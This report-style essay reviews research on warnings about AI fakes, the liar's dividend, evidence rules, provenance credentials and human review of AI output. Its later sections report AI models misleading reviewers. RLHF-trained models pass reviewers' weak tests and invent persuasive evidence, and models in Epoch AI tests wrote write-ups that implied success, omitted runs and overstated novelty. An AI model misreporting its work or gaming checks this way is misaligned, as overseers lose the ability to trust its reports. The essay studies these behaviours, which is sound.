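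The two results are compatible if people learn the base rate only from falsehoods they can recognise. Many false headlines clash with what readers already know, so a feed full of them feels unreliable. People who cannot tell deepfakes from genuine clips get no such signal, however many deepfakes they see. Evidence from children is consistent with this. In *Exposure to detectable inaccuracies makes children more diligent fact-checkers of novel claims*, Orticio, Meyer and Kidd had children aged four to seven hear statements that were either all true or included some obvious errors. The more errors the children had heard, the more evidence they gathered before accepting a claim about something new.

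The children could check the claim and did so, rather than simply answering "false" more often. Adults in most headline experiments can only give a rating, so any extra caution has to appear as disbelief. If adults also check claims when they are free to look things up, rating experiments will exaggerate how much true news a wary public rejects.

They may also exaggerate it because they show people an unusually high share of fake news. *The news we use*, a review of the headlines that psychologists choose for their studies, cites an estimate that fake news may make up less than 1% of the news people consume. Even the condition with the least fake news in Altay's experiments had 17%. *Misinformation in action* did find a similar association at ordinary levels of exposure, using records of real browsing to link visits to fake news sites with lower trust in mainstream media across party lines.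 But people who already distrust the mainstream press may seek out such sites, and the correlation cannot fully separate this explanation from an effect of the sites themselves.

### Raising belief in true news

Pfänder and Altay found that people err more by doubting true news than by believing false news, and Hoes and colleagues found that several common interventions add to this doubt. Some researchers have therefore tried to help people recognise reliable news. While warnings may make people doubt true news, these efforts could make people more trusting in general, which would lead them to believe more false news too.

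van Erkel, van Aelst and colleagues (2024), in *Combating Disinformation with News Literacy Interventions*, tested this with 3,616 people in the Netherlands and Flanders in spring 2023. Three groups read tips on the same five subjects, which were an article's purpose, sources, date, language and pictures. For one group the tips explained how to spot "fake news", for another how to recognise reliable news, and for the third they did some of each. A control group read no tips.

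Everyone then read two short articles about food safety. The true one, on pesticides, came from the Dutch public broadcaster. The researchers invented the false one, which claimed that genetically modified food causes cancer. The table shows how the tips changed accuracy ratings on a seven-point scale, compared with the control group.

| Tips | False article | True article |
|---|---|---|
| How to spot fake news | −0.28 | −0.05 (not significant) |
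| How to recognise reliable news | −0.15 | +0.03 (not significant) |
| Mixed | −0.22 | +0.08 (not significant) |

The tips about reliable news lowered belief in the false article, though by less than the tips about fake news did. The mixed tips look best. Van Erkel and colleagues write that these tips led people to see accurate news as more accurate, but that holds only in comparison with the fake-news tips (p = 0.010). The gain of 0.08 over reading no tips could be chance.

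Small differences on true articles would still matter a great deal outside the experiment. If the estimates were exact and applied to the invented feed of 1,000 items, the fake-news tips would remove a total of 14 rating points of belief from the 50 false items and about 48 from the 950 true ones. The mixed tips would remove 11 points from the false items and add 76 to the true ones. But the data are compatible with the fake-news tips slightly raising belief in true news, and each person judged only one true article. That article was neutrally written and cited its sources, so it fitted the tips well. Readers might have been less likely to believe a true report from an unpolished local website.

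Some versions of the false article in the experiment cited a respected national research institute, and others cited nobody. Readers without tips rated the two about equally, but those with tips gave the version with a source 3.7 and the version without one 3.45. They had started to look for sources, although this result was clear in Flanders and not in the Netherlands. However, the tips did little to reduce belief in a false article that named a good source.

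Forgers can exploit trust in news outlets by naming one as their source. Vaccari, Chadwick and colleagues (2025), in *Credibility as a Double-Edged Sword*, showed 2,580 British WhatsApp users true or false news messages that named either BBC News or no source. Naming the BBC made messages more credible. People who respond to AI fakes by relying on trusted outlets therefore need to confirm that the outlet really published the item, for instance by visiting its website, as the German subscribers did.

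Another approach to supporting true news is to tell people how rare false news is. Hameleers and van der Meer (2026), in *Striking the balance between fake and real*, gave some of 1,105 Americans an ordinary warning about misinformation and others a warning that also stressed how much information is honest. Neither warning had an overall effect on how well people told true from false. The effects depended on how much people trusted the media beforehand. Hameleers and van der Meer suggest matching the message to the audience, which would be difficult for a newspaper or ministry that has to address everyone. Hoes's team had also found that adding such a reassurance did not protect belief in true claims.

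Another approach gives people a reason to believe particular items. Nichols (2025), in *A Market-Based Approach to Combat Misinformation*, tested a platform feature called Truth Warrants, which lets users accept financial responsibility for the accuracy of what they share. Across three large studies, the feature improved the quality of the news people shared, increased how accurate they thought news was, and drew more attention to true headlines. Sperber's argument about vigilance helps explain why this could work. Unlike an anonymous account, a user who has put up money has something to lose, and readers can consider that without examining the picture.

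## Real evidence dismissed as fake

Some people benefit when the public disbelieves true news. For example, a politician may benefit from calling a genuine recording a deepfake. Chesney and Citron named this benefit the liar's dividend. If warnings about AI fakes increase it, they help guilty people escape blame, a harm that tests of accuracy cannot measure.

### Why a false denial can pay

The argument is that once people learn that anyone can now make a convincing fake, they see some chance that a damaging recording is fake, even when nothing about it looks wrong. A denial that would once have sounded absurd then becomes believable, and the accused person loses little by trying it.

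*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) distinguishes two strategies politicians can use to dismiss real evidence as fake. One is to spread uncertainty by suggesting that nobody knows what to believe any more. In 2017 the Spanish foreign minister, Alfonso Dastis, responded to photographs of police violence in Catalonia by saying that he had seen fake photos dating back to 2012, and urged patience. The other is to rally supporters by blaming opponents. Jim Fouts, an American mayor, was taped making derogatory remarks about women and Black people. Experts had confirmed that the tapes were real, but he called them "phony" and accused his opponents of using them to hijack a Martin Luther King Day ceremony.

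A careful viewer would consider how often guilty people make such denials. Suppose that everyone shown in a deepfake denies it, while a share g of the people shown in genuine recordings falsely call them fake and the rest apologise. After a denial,

odds that the video is fake = prior odds × 1/g

The table shows the result for two invented starting points.

| Chance of a fake before any response | After a denial, if half of the guilty deny | After a denial, if all of the guilty deny | After an apology |
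|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 1% | 0% |
| 20% | 33% | 20% | 0% |

When viewers think fakes are rare, a guilty person gains almost nothing by falsely denying real evidence. If they think there is a 20% chance that the evidence is fake, a denial can add 13 percentage points of doubt. If every guilty person denies, a denial doesn't change what viewers believe, and the victim of a deepfake can't clear his name by denying it either. But the liar still benefits from the 20% doubt, which an apology would have ended. A false denial therefore appears to gain more when compared with an apology than with no response, which matters when comparing experiments.

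### Five experiments in the United States

Schiff and colleagues ran five online experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants learned about a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had made an insensitive or embarrassing comment. In two of the experiments, some people watched the original video and others read a transcript, while in the other three everyone read text.

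In most of the experiments, participants then saw either no response from the politician or a statement the researchers had written for him. Williamson's *How politicians' claims of "fake news" undermine political accountability* quotes one version, which argued that "you can't know what's true these days with so much misinformation out there". Another blamed opponents and appealed to supporters. When the scandal was on video, the statement called the video a deepfake. Participants then said whether they would support, defend, vote for or donate to the politician.

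The table shows the gain in support compared with no response, in standard deviations, for the two experiments that included video.

| Scandal shown as | False claim | February 2021 | November 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Nobody can know what is true | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Text | Opponents are behind it | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Video | Nobody can know what is true | not significant | not significant |
| Video | Opponents are behind it | not significant | 0.14 |

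In the first experiment, 44% of the people who read about a scandal and saw no response from the politician said they would not support him. Among those who saw either false claim, 32% to 34% said so. The claims also worked across party lines. When the politician blamed opponents, support rose by 0.28 standard deviations in his own party and by 0.17 in the other. On average, though, people in the other party only moved from strong to milder opposition, which would not win him many votes.

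It is less certain that the claims worked by making people doubt the story. In the last experiment, the team asked whether the politician "really said" the offensive words. Among people who saw no response, 44% thought so, compared with 35% or 36% after a false claim. The other experiments that compared a claim with no response used vaguer questions and found no significant drop in belief. The claims may instead have worked because some people admire a politician who fights back.

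The false claims did not significantly lower trust in the media compared with no response. Trust was 0.12 standard deviations lower after a false claim than after an apology, but perhaps only because an apology confirms what journalists reported. In one experiment, a fact-check rejecting the false claim eliminated its benefit. That benefit was only 0.08 standard deviations and of borderline significance, so the result doesn't show that a fact-check would undo the larger gains in the other experiments.

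The most important comparison for judging the effect of awareness is between a claim of misinformation and an ordinary denial. Schiff's team tested this in one experiment, using text. The claim of misinformation produced 0.06 standard deviations more support than the ordinary denial, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.167). This result is consistent with ordinary false denials, which politicians used long before deepfakes, working nearly as well. Awareness of fakes may also have made ordinary denials more believable. The team did not vary what participants knew about fakes, so the experiments show that false denials can increase support but not how much warnings add to that effect.

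### A German experiment with video

False denials seemed fairly ineffective against video in the American experiments. Grohmann, Halle and Appel reached a different conclusion in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, based on an experiment in early 2024. They showed a German sample of 182 people, most of them students, a genuine clip of an American state politician, either Dade Phelan or Robin Comey, slurring a speech. Participants imagined finding the clip on social media with a claim that the politician was drunk. They then read an invented statement in which the politician either called the video a deepfake or apologised.

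Participants rated the politician's leadership ability from 1 to 7. Phelan scored 4.39 after the deepfake claim and 2.97 after the apology, and Comey scored 4.07 and 3.01 respectively. The overall difference was about 1.1 standard deviations, more than four times the largest effect in the table above. Participants were also more inclined to think the video was manipulated after the deepfake claim, by about 0.7 standard deviations. General trust in the media did not differ significantly.

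This effect is hard to interpret because the lie was compared only with an apology. Without a group that saw no response, it is unclear how much the lie helped and how much the apology hurt. Grohmann and colleagues estimated that greater suspicion of the video accounted for 0.20 of the 1.22-point difference in leadership ratings, or about a sixth, so most of the difference seems to have come from something else. Apologising for apparent drunkenness at work comes close to admitting incompetence, and participants' ratings covered competence.

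An apology doesn't always lose so much support. In Schiff's one experiment that included apologies, a false claim earned only 0.10 standard deviations more support than an apology did. The scandal in that experiment was an offensive remark, for which an apology may win some forgiveness. The kind of scandal and the choice of comparison could together explain much of the gap between the German and American results.

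The timing of the studies may also matter. Between Schiff's two video experiments, the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% to 8%, and false deepfake claims that blamed opponents began to work against video. Writing for Brookings, Schiff's team suggested that false deepfake claims might become more effective as awareness grew. But the second experiment came just after the 2022 elections and drew participants from a different survey company, so awareness is only one possible reason for the change. Grohmann's team instead used the message of general uncertainty, which had failed against video even in the November 2022 experiment.

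Differences in country and familiarity seem to explain the gap less well. The Germans had no stake in American state politics, but Schiff's text claims swayed people with and without a stake. Grohmann and colleagues note that half of Schiff's videos were somewhat familiar to participants, which may have made them harder to doubt. But false claims worked against the transcripts, which described the same scandals. A direct test would show three groups the same recent clip, with either a deepfake claim, an apology or no response.

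The German results suggest that people can doubt a video even when no one has falsely called it fake. On the scale for manipulation, 4 meant "undecided", and Phelan's video scored 4.09 even among people who had just read his apology for it. The researchers had defined deepfakes before asking, which probably acted as a mild general warning.

### Disputed recordings in 2026

Viewers dismissed a genuine video of Netanyahu as fake because he appeared to have a sixth finger. In March 2026 he posted what the *New York Times* called a "proof of life" video, according to a reference in the encyclopaedia article *Liar's dividend*. He had nothing to gain from viewers' doubts. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), a study of Sudan, treats this as a separate problem, in which people who receive true information decide by themselves that it is fake. Politicians can exploit such doubt, but it can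 also hurt them.

President Emmanuel Macron's remarks after riots in France on 17 October 2026 are harder to classify. Four days later, he blamed foreign leaders for exploiting the country's tense social climate, according to *Macron blasts 'stupid' claims by Trump and others*, by the Associated Press journalist Petrequin (2026). He also accused them of amplifying AI-generated images. Macron spoke of scenes that never happened, a phrase Boero (2026) used for the title of *Des scènes qui ne se sont jamais passées*. But he did not say which images he meant, according to *Macron's AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence* (Popular AI, 2026), which drew on Agence France-Presse reporting.

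Fact-checkers confirmed that fakes were circulating. Full Fact's *Photo of elderly French couple 'stripped and robbed' during riots is AI* (2026) showed that a viral picture of an elderly couple in their underwear, supposedly robbed and stripped by rioters, was AI-made. Lee and Summers, in *Fake footage of French riots spreads online*, found other AI-generated material, along with old footage unrelated to the riots.

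Macron was therefore right that some of the images were fake, and this reporting does not show him dismissing any particular genuine recording, so his remarks are not a proven case of the liar's dividend. But the violence was also real, and he warned of AI images without identifying them. Someone who wants to disbelieve genuine footage of the riots can cite that general warning as easily as someone who has spotted a fake. If he had listed the images, journalists could have checked each one.

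### Deepfake claims in court

Courts offer a better record because a judge has to rule on each disputed recording. *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed* (Brown, 2026) describes the Iowa Supreme Court's decision in *State v. Amyda*, which was in the news in October 2026. A woman had received a video of someone sexually abusing her while she slept. She recognised her bedroom, her clothing and a distinctive tattoo on the defendant's hand. Police never found the device that made the recording, and the defence argued that AI could have fabricated it.

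The court upheld the conviction. The defendant's lawyer had pointed to well-known deepfakes but offered no evidence that anyone had manipulated this video. The details the woman recognised also made a forgery less likely, because a forger would have needed to know and reproduce them. *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026) describes similar reasoning in *R. v. Medow*, a 2025 Ontario case. The court there accepted that deepfakes were improving but rejected unsupported claims that police body-camera footage was a deepfake.

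Kellner (2025), in *The End of Reality*, lists earlier American attempts to dismiss real evidence as fake. In one, Tesla's lawyers suggested that a video of statements by the company's head could be a deepfake. The attempt failed, according to a University of Colorado (2025) article on what one of its researchers calls the "deepfake defense". She fears that if lawyers keep using this defense, jurors will give little weight to genuine footage.

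Such claims still seem to be rare in US federal courts. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reported that 15 of 931 judges (1.6%) in a Federal Judicial Center survey had faced a deepfake challenge. The survey did not cover state courts, where cases like *Amyda* arise, and some of the 15 may have dealt with real deepfakes rather than false claims about genuine evidence.

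Starling Lab's *This Isn't Our First Rodeo* (2026) summarises a talk by Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, who thinks existing rules are adequate. Courts have long dealt with faked photographs, and lawyers risk their licences if they knowingly submit false evidence. She knew of no case in which a lawyer had knowingly tried to submit a deepfake. The deepfake defence, by contrast, has appeared in court, as Chesney and Citron predicted, but judges have not accepted it without evidence.

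Claiming that real evidence is fake can help the person making the claim even when it fails. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) considers a military commander who faces a recording of himself giving an unlawful order and says that someone cloned his voice. Even if the judges at the International Criminal Court don't believe him, he may delay the trial, force the prosecution to pay for experts and give his supporters a reason to dismiss the evidence. Counting only successful claims would miss these benefits.

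Jurors may also be easier to persuade than judges expect. Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026) describes a test in which 1,783 adults, including judges, lawyers and law students, judged whether 28 images, videos, audio clips and passages of text were genuine or AI-generated. Overall, they did slightly worse than chance. They accepted too many fake images and audio clips, but dismissed too many genuine videos and texts. Legal training did not help, and people were most confident about the medium they judged worst.

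The study's participants judged items in isolation, whereas jurors hear witnesses, learn where a recording came from and discuss it with one another. A mock trial would better test the deepfake defence, especially if the researchers varied whether a lawyer raised it and whether the recording was genuine.

### Proposed US rules of evidence

The committee that drafts the US federal rules of evidence has so far decided against a new rule on deepfakes. Its chair, Judge Jesse Furman, explained in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) that few courts had encountered the problem. Under the current Rule 901, a party offering a video needs only enough evidence for a reasonable person to find it authentic. The committee has drafted an addition, Rule 901(c), in case that standard proves too weak.

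Under the draft rule, someone who calls a recording an AI fabrication must first present enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. If they do, the other side must show that the recording is more likely than not authentic. Simply calling a recording a deepfake would therefore not force the other side to pay for an expert.

The draft's explanatory note also discusses the liar's dividend and argues that judges can already stop lawyers from telling juries that nothing they see can be trusted. In one case, an appeals court approved a judge's refusal to let the defence demonstrate how easily people can fake a text message, because the demonstration had no connection to the messages in evidence. In another, a court overturned a judgment after the winning side's lawyer had claimed, without basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured".

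The first requirement involves the same trade-off as a viewer's threshold for saying "fake". If it is too easy to meet, people can delay trials with baseless claims, but if it is too hard, a defendant who cannot afford an expert may be unable to challenge a real deepfake. Wang, Cerrone and Sevier would set a lower requirement than the committee's, asking only for a specific reason to believe that AI generated or materially altered the evidence. Their proposal would give more protection against fakes but would probably lead to more hearings about genuine recordings.

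A separate draft, Rule 707, covers evidence acknowledged to be AI-generated, such as a program's comparison of two artworks, so it would not decide whether a video is a deepfake. The committee revised it in May 2026 but did not send it forward, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that it could not take effect for more than three years. The committee planned to discuss both drafts with outside experts at an October 2026 symposium, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. An abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog on 25 November still described both as under consideration.

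### Credentials for genuine files

A viewer scrolling through a feed cannot call witnesses as a court can, but a provenance credential is meant to give them something to check. The credential is verifiable data, attached to a file, about the file's origin and edits. The main standard, C2PA, uses cryptographic signatures.

When a photographer takes a picture, the camera computes a short digital fingerprint of the file. It then uses a secret key to sign the fingerprint and details such as the time and the device. Editing software can add a signed record of each change. A viewer's app then checks the signatures and computes the fingerprint again. If someone has altered the picture without recording the change, the fingerprints won't match.

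A valid credential, which is a signed record of how someone made a file, makes a false denial harder to believe. A politician who called a real photograph fake would have to explain how a forger got a signature from a real camera. But *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) points out that credentials cannot verify that the event took place. A camera would also sign a photograph of actors staging it. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2026) adds that credentials fail if someone has tampered with the camera, if a platform strips the data from the file, or if viewers have no easy way to check them.

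Some AI generators hide a watermark, a pattern in the pixels or sound of what they make, that a detector can look for. Finding a watermark is good evidence that AI made or altered the file, but finding none is weaker evidence that a recording is genuine, because some fakes have no watermark. If a share w of fakes carry a detectable watermark and genuine files never do, finding none multiplies the odds of a fake by 1 − w. With w at 60%, that would lower a 20% chance of a fake to about 9%. However, people who want to deceive can choose a generator that adds no watermark, so w may be much lower for the fakes they make.

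Credentials can also cast doubt on genuine files that lack them. The table uses the invented feed of 950 genuine items and 50 fakes, and assumes that fakes never carry a valid credential. As more of the genuine items acquire credentials, fakes make up a larger share of the items without them.

| Genuine items with credentials | Genuine items without | Fakes without | Share of items without credentials that are fake |
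|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 931 | 50 | 5% |
| 50% | 475 | 50 | 10% |
| 80% | 190 | 50 | 21% |
| 95% | 47 or 48 | 50 | 51% |

While credentials are rare, a missing one is almost no evidence that an item is fake, and viewers are wrong to treat it as suspicious. Once most genuine items have credentials, extra suspicion of those without them becomes reasonable on average, but it is still unfair to people who could not have obtained one. A witness whose phone cannot sign videos would send an unsigned file whether it was genuine or fake, so the missing signature is not evidence of dishonesty.

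Pfefferkorn worries about this happening in court. She contrasts people who own $9,000 cameras that attach C2PA credentials with people who have ordinary smartphones and may already struggle to get jurors to believe them. A lawyer could tell the jury that a trustworthy photograph would have a credential. That argument would sound more specific than just calling the photograph a deepfake, but it would be no better founded if the photograph came from an ordinary phone.

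In experiments on labels, people treated a missing AI label as a sign that an image was authentic. They could also treat a missing credential as a sign that a real recording is fake. *I Hear, Therefore I Trust* (2026), an experiment that attached provenance labels to about half of its speech clips, draws on the argument that labels vouching for content may build trust better than disclosure alone. But the more viewers rely on such labels, the more they may doubt recordings that lack them, including real ones.

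*Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) recommends that social media sites display credentials by default, and calls for research on how to do so without discrediting genuine files that have none. One option is to begin with sources that could sign nearly everything they publish. *The Generative AI Paradox* suggests prioritising official announcements, widely read news, election information and legal evidence. If a news agency signed all its pictures, people would have good reason to suspect an unsigned picture bearing its name, but no new reason to suspect an unsigned clip from a bystander's phone.

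## Human reviewers warned that AI output may be wrong

An overseer judges whether an AI system's answer, code or research is good enough to accept. Credentials that can help viewers tell photographs from generated pictures do not help her, because she already knows that AI produced the work and needs to know whether it is right. A warning that AI makes mistakes could help her catch more faulty work, or it could make her less willing to accept any work, good or faulty.

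The measures used for deepfakes also apply to reviewing AI output. A hit is now a faulty output that the reviewer catches, and a false alarm is a sound output that she rejects. A positive c now means that she leans towards accepting. Researchers call accepting faulty output over-reliance and rejecting sound output under-reliance.

A viewer who learns that a video of a supposed event is a deepfake usually has enough reason to stop treating it as evidence. A reviewer of AI output can't judge quality by origin, because AI made everything in her queue, so getting better at recognising AI output would not help her. She has to check the content or the evidence behind it. She can often do this more directly than a viewer can, by running a program, opening a cited document or repeating a calculation.

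### Why polish is a poor guide

A person's fluent technical explanation is a reasonable sign of the competence that Sperber's vigilant listeners look for, because someone who doesn't know the subject struggles to produce one. Suppose 90% of experts and 30% of bluffers can give a fluent explanation. Hearing one then triples the odds that the speaker is an expert. A language model might be equally fluent in 99% of its right answers and 97% of its wrong ones (all these numbers are invented). Its fluency would barely change the odds that an answer is right, but a listener used to human speakers might still treat it as a good sign.

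A model's stated confidence has a similar weakness. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) cites two relevant studies. Xiong and colleagues found that language models often overstate their confidence when asked how sure they are, particularly on specialised subjects. Better confidence scores may not be enough to fix this problem for reviewers. In an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, scores brought people's trust closer to the system's real accuracy but did not improve their decisions. A reviewer who sees a score of 80% can expect one answer in five to be wrong but cannot use the score to identify which one.

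### A warning that seemed to work

*Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024) offers the most encouraging evidence for a general warning. The researchers gave 419 US adults 18 questions with answers from GPT-3.5, a model then used in ChatGPT. Six answers were correct, and the researchers had prompted the model to add a subtle invention to six others and a glaring one to the remaining six. In one case, the colour white became a pale violet in the subtle version and neon green in the glaring one. For about half the participants, every answer came with a warning that it "may contain inaccurate information about people, places, or facts".

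The warning lowered the average rating of glaring fabrications from 2.56 to 2.30 on a five-point scale, and of subtle ones from 3.29 to 3.13. Accurate answers scored 3.98 without the warning and 4.00 with it. The share of glaring fabrications that people marked as inaccurate rose from 48% to 57%, and the share of subtle ones from 25% to 32%.

The notice had no significant effect on ratings of sound answers, and the published test statistics imply that it lowered them by at most about 0.08 points, at 95% confidence. Suspicion of every answer would probably have lowered them more, because ratings of the subtle inventions fell by twice that amount. The warning therefore seems to have sharpened people's judgement. General warnings about AI fakes mostly failed to do this, perhaps because viewers had so little information to judge by. Nahar's participants could check an answer against what they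 already knew, and the notice may have prompted them to do so.

The result may not carry over to a working reviewer. Two thirds of the answers were faulty, far more than most people would tolerate from a tool they use every day. If only 50 answers in 1,000 were faulty, even a drop of 0.08 points per sound answer would lower belief ratings by a total of 76 points for sound answers and about 11 for faulty ones. The researchers had also asked for the false details to be invented. Mistakes that a model makes by itself may be harder to spot than neon green, and even with the warning, people failed to mark about two thirds of the subtle inventions as inaccurate. The warning also did not make people less likely to "like" or share the faulty answers.

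### Explanations that raise acceptance

Current AI systems often give an account of their reasoning along with an answer. Palod's team tested whether this helps people who can't solve the problem themselves. The participants, who had finished high school, judged whether answers to physics, chemistry and mathematics problems from a hard Indian engineering entrance exam were correct. The answers came from the model DeepSeek R1, and half were wrong. Each participant judged eight answers and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. The team assigned 25 people to each of five conditions.

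The table gives both kinds of error, worked out from the published accuracy figures.

| Shown with the answer | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47% | 39% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 48% | 35% | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Full reasoning | 45% | 24% | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Argument for the answer | 42% | 25% | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Arguments for and against | 53% | 32% | 0.5 | 0.2 |

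Palod and colleagues conclude that only the arguments for and against helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, but their figures don't support that. People who saw the full reasoning had the same overall accuracy (60.4%) as people who saw the arguments, and a slightly higher d′, which measures how well people tell right answers from wrong ones. They also had a lower threshold for accepting answers, so they accepted more of both kinds. With so few people in each condition, chance could explain most of the differences in d′.

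It is more plausible that one-sided explanations make people more likely to accept an answer. Participants accepted 57% of the answers shown alone and 65–66% of those shown with full reasoning or an argument in favour. Palod's team cites experiments by Bansal and colleagues and by Kim and colleagues in which explanations also increased agreement with both right and wrong output.

Which presentation is better depends on how often the system is wrong. In a test where half the answers are wrong, the two-sided version looks better because people caught more errors with it. If 50 of 1,000 answers were wrong, these rates imply that people shown the two-sided version would catch about 4 more errors than people shown the full reasoning, but would also reject about 79 more right answers.

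Measures against over-reliance can have the same drawback. In another experiment that Palod's team summarises, Bo and colleagues tried several ways of making people rely less on a language model's advice. People followed bad advice less often but became no better at relying on the model only when it was right.

### Output trained to win approval

Deepfakes improve partly because their makers want them to look real. Wrong AI answers could also become more convincing, without anyone intending it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and developers train the first model to score well on those predictions. If raters approve of wrong answers that look right, the training rewards such answers.

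Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how well reviewers judged a model's output before and after its RLHF training. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer about a long passage, which they could consult. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own test cases.

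Training barely made the outputs more correct, but reviewers approved more of them. The share of wrong answers they approved rose from 41% to 65% with one version of the predicted ratings and from 47% to 70% with another. For wrong programs, it rose from 30% to 48%. (Wen's team calls these approvals false positives, but in this report's terms they are misses.) Reviewers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they had not become lazier.

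The programming task shows how the reviewers' cues failed. In a pilot, reviewers had typically tried two or three simple tests on each program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests. After training, some of its wrong programs passed every test a reviewer wrote, three to five in all, whereas the untrained model's wrong programs usually failed the first. The trained model's code was also harder to read, so reviewers depended more on their tests. In the reading task, reviewers found the trained model's invented evidence more convincing than the untrained model's.

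Wen and colleagues' measures don't include the share of right outputs that reviewers rejected, so it is unclear whether training made right and wrong outputs harder to tell apart or made both more persuasive.

The way they trained the model is also open to a serious objection. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that it cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. The model that supplied the predicted ratings was not given the passages, so it could not reward correct answers, only plausible arguments. When the critics repeated the training for one of the two reading set-ups, with full passages and a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% instead of staying near 50%.

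Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the part with human reviewers, or retrain the model in the other two set-ups. They also accept that training on human approval can reward a model for misleading people. Their work undermines the claim that ordinary RLHF has effects this large. But the reviewers' errors were real, so the original experiment is good evidence of what happens once a system's output has adapted to the checks people use.

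In a different set-up, *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that evaluators gave more than 80% of a model's responses the top rating after RLHF. After this training, the model also produced more unverified claims, empty rhetoric, evasive wording and true but misleading statements in a test based on a marketplace. High approval is therefore weak evidence that a system has become more accurate.

### AI critics and the bugs they invent

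Another response is to give the reviewer an AI critic that points out possible faults. Unlike a general warning, a critic's comment refers to a particular line, which the reviewer can examine. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to do this for code. They compared it with contractors who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review.

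Contractors hid bugs in code that ChatGPT had written, so the faults were known in advance. CriticGPT caught many more of these bugs than a second contractor did. On code with natural errors, evaluators preferred its reviews to human ones 63% of the time. It also reported more nonexistent bugs and made more trivial complaints than human reviewers did. Contractors who started from its comments and deleted the ones they judged wrong wrote more thorough reviews than contractors working alone. Their reviews contained fewer false bugs than CriticGPT's, but more than those of unaided contractors.

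McAleese and colleagues found that the more comments a critic makes, the more likely it is to mention the real bug, but also an imaginary one. This trade-off resembles the one a viewer faces in setting a threshold for saying "fake". They could adjust the balance by making the reviews longer or shorter, but did not know which setting was best. For a given number of false claims, contractors and critic together were more thorough than the critic alone, so human checking did more than move the threshold.

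The team also ran the critic on ChatGPT answers that a first rater had called flawless. When it flagged a problem, a person reviewed the answer again. These reviewers substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases and found nothing that mattered much in the other 76%. Second raters without the critic gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. Part of the gap arises because reviewers with the critic saw only answers it had flagged, but good selection is useful in itself.

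Critics' comments did not significantly help contractors with the hardest material. The contractors had 20 minutes to pick which of two programs solved a difficult competition problem, without running either. This result is from 2024, and stronger critics may do better, but they will also have to examine stronger programs.

False alarms are also harder to count in this work than with photographs. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) tested AI judges on answers that were meant to follow from supplied sources. The judges flagged some answers that had avoided the false claim the researchers were trying to induce. People examined 25 of these apparent false alarms and found a different error in 22 of the answers, while two came from labelling mistakes and one was unclear. An experiment that counts every output without the planted error as correct can therefore make a careful reviewer look too suspicious.

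### Research reports and code in 2026

Reviewers now receive work much longer than the answers in these experiments. In a test by the research group Epoch AI, two AI models each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to invent a new training method. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, reported that the better one, GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15% of the improvement that human researchers had gained from a recent method, after an adjustment for speed. The other, Claude Fable 5, achieved no improvement. Both models' write-ups nevertheless suggested that they had succeeded.

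Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to get a lucky score. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten runs will beat the average by about 1.5 points even if the method does nothing. Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol left them out. Both also exaggerated how new their methods were.

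Sol's write-up left out some runs, so the reviewers could not have discovered them by reading it more carefully. They found the problem in the models' working records, and had to check every result. A warning that AI research may be wrong would have helped only if it had led them to those records. Knowledge of the subject also helps. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* describes AI agents that spent six days on the questions behind two unpublished papers and did all the engineering without help. The human researchers who had written those papers reviewed the agents' versions and rejected both.

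These tasks were demanding, and a reviewer of routine work would find fewer faults. Quality still varies a good deal on ordinary professional work, though. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) graded AI on tasks that Epoch's own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research, and the leading models averaged 65%. The score measures how well the outputs met a list of requirements, so it doesn't mean that 35% of the outputs were faulty.

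The larger problem for code may be volume. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a business software company whose technology chief had set a goal of doubling output with AI. By April 2026 the developers were submitting 3.1 times as many code changes as in early 2025, and AI had written about 90% of them. The number of reviewers had grown only 1.5 times, so each handled about twice as many changes.

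People reviewed 68% of changes, down from 89%, and left written comments on 21%, down from 39%. Automated review rose from about 19% of changes to about 84%. Because the total number of changes had tripled, people still commented on roughly two thirds more changes than before, but roughly nine times as many changes had no human review.

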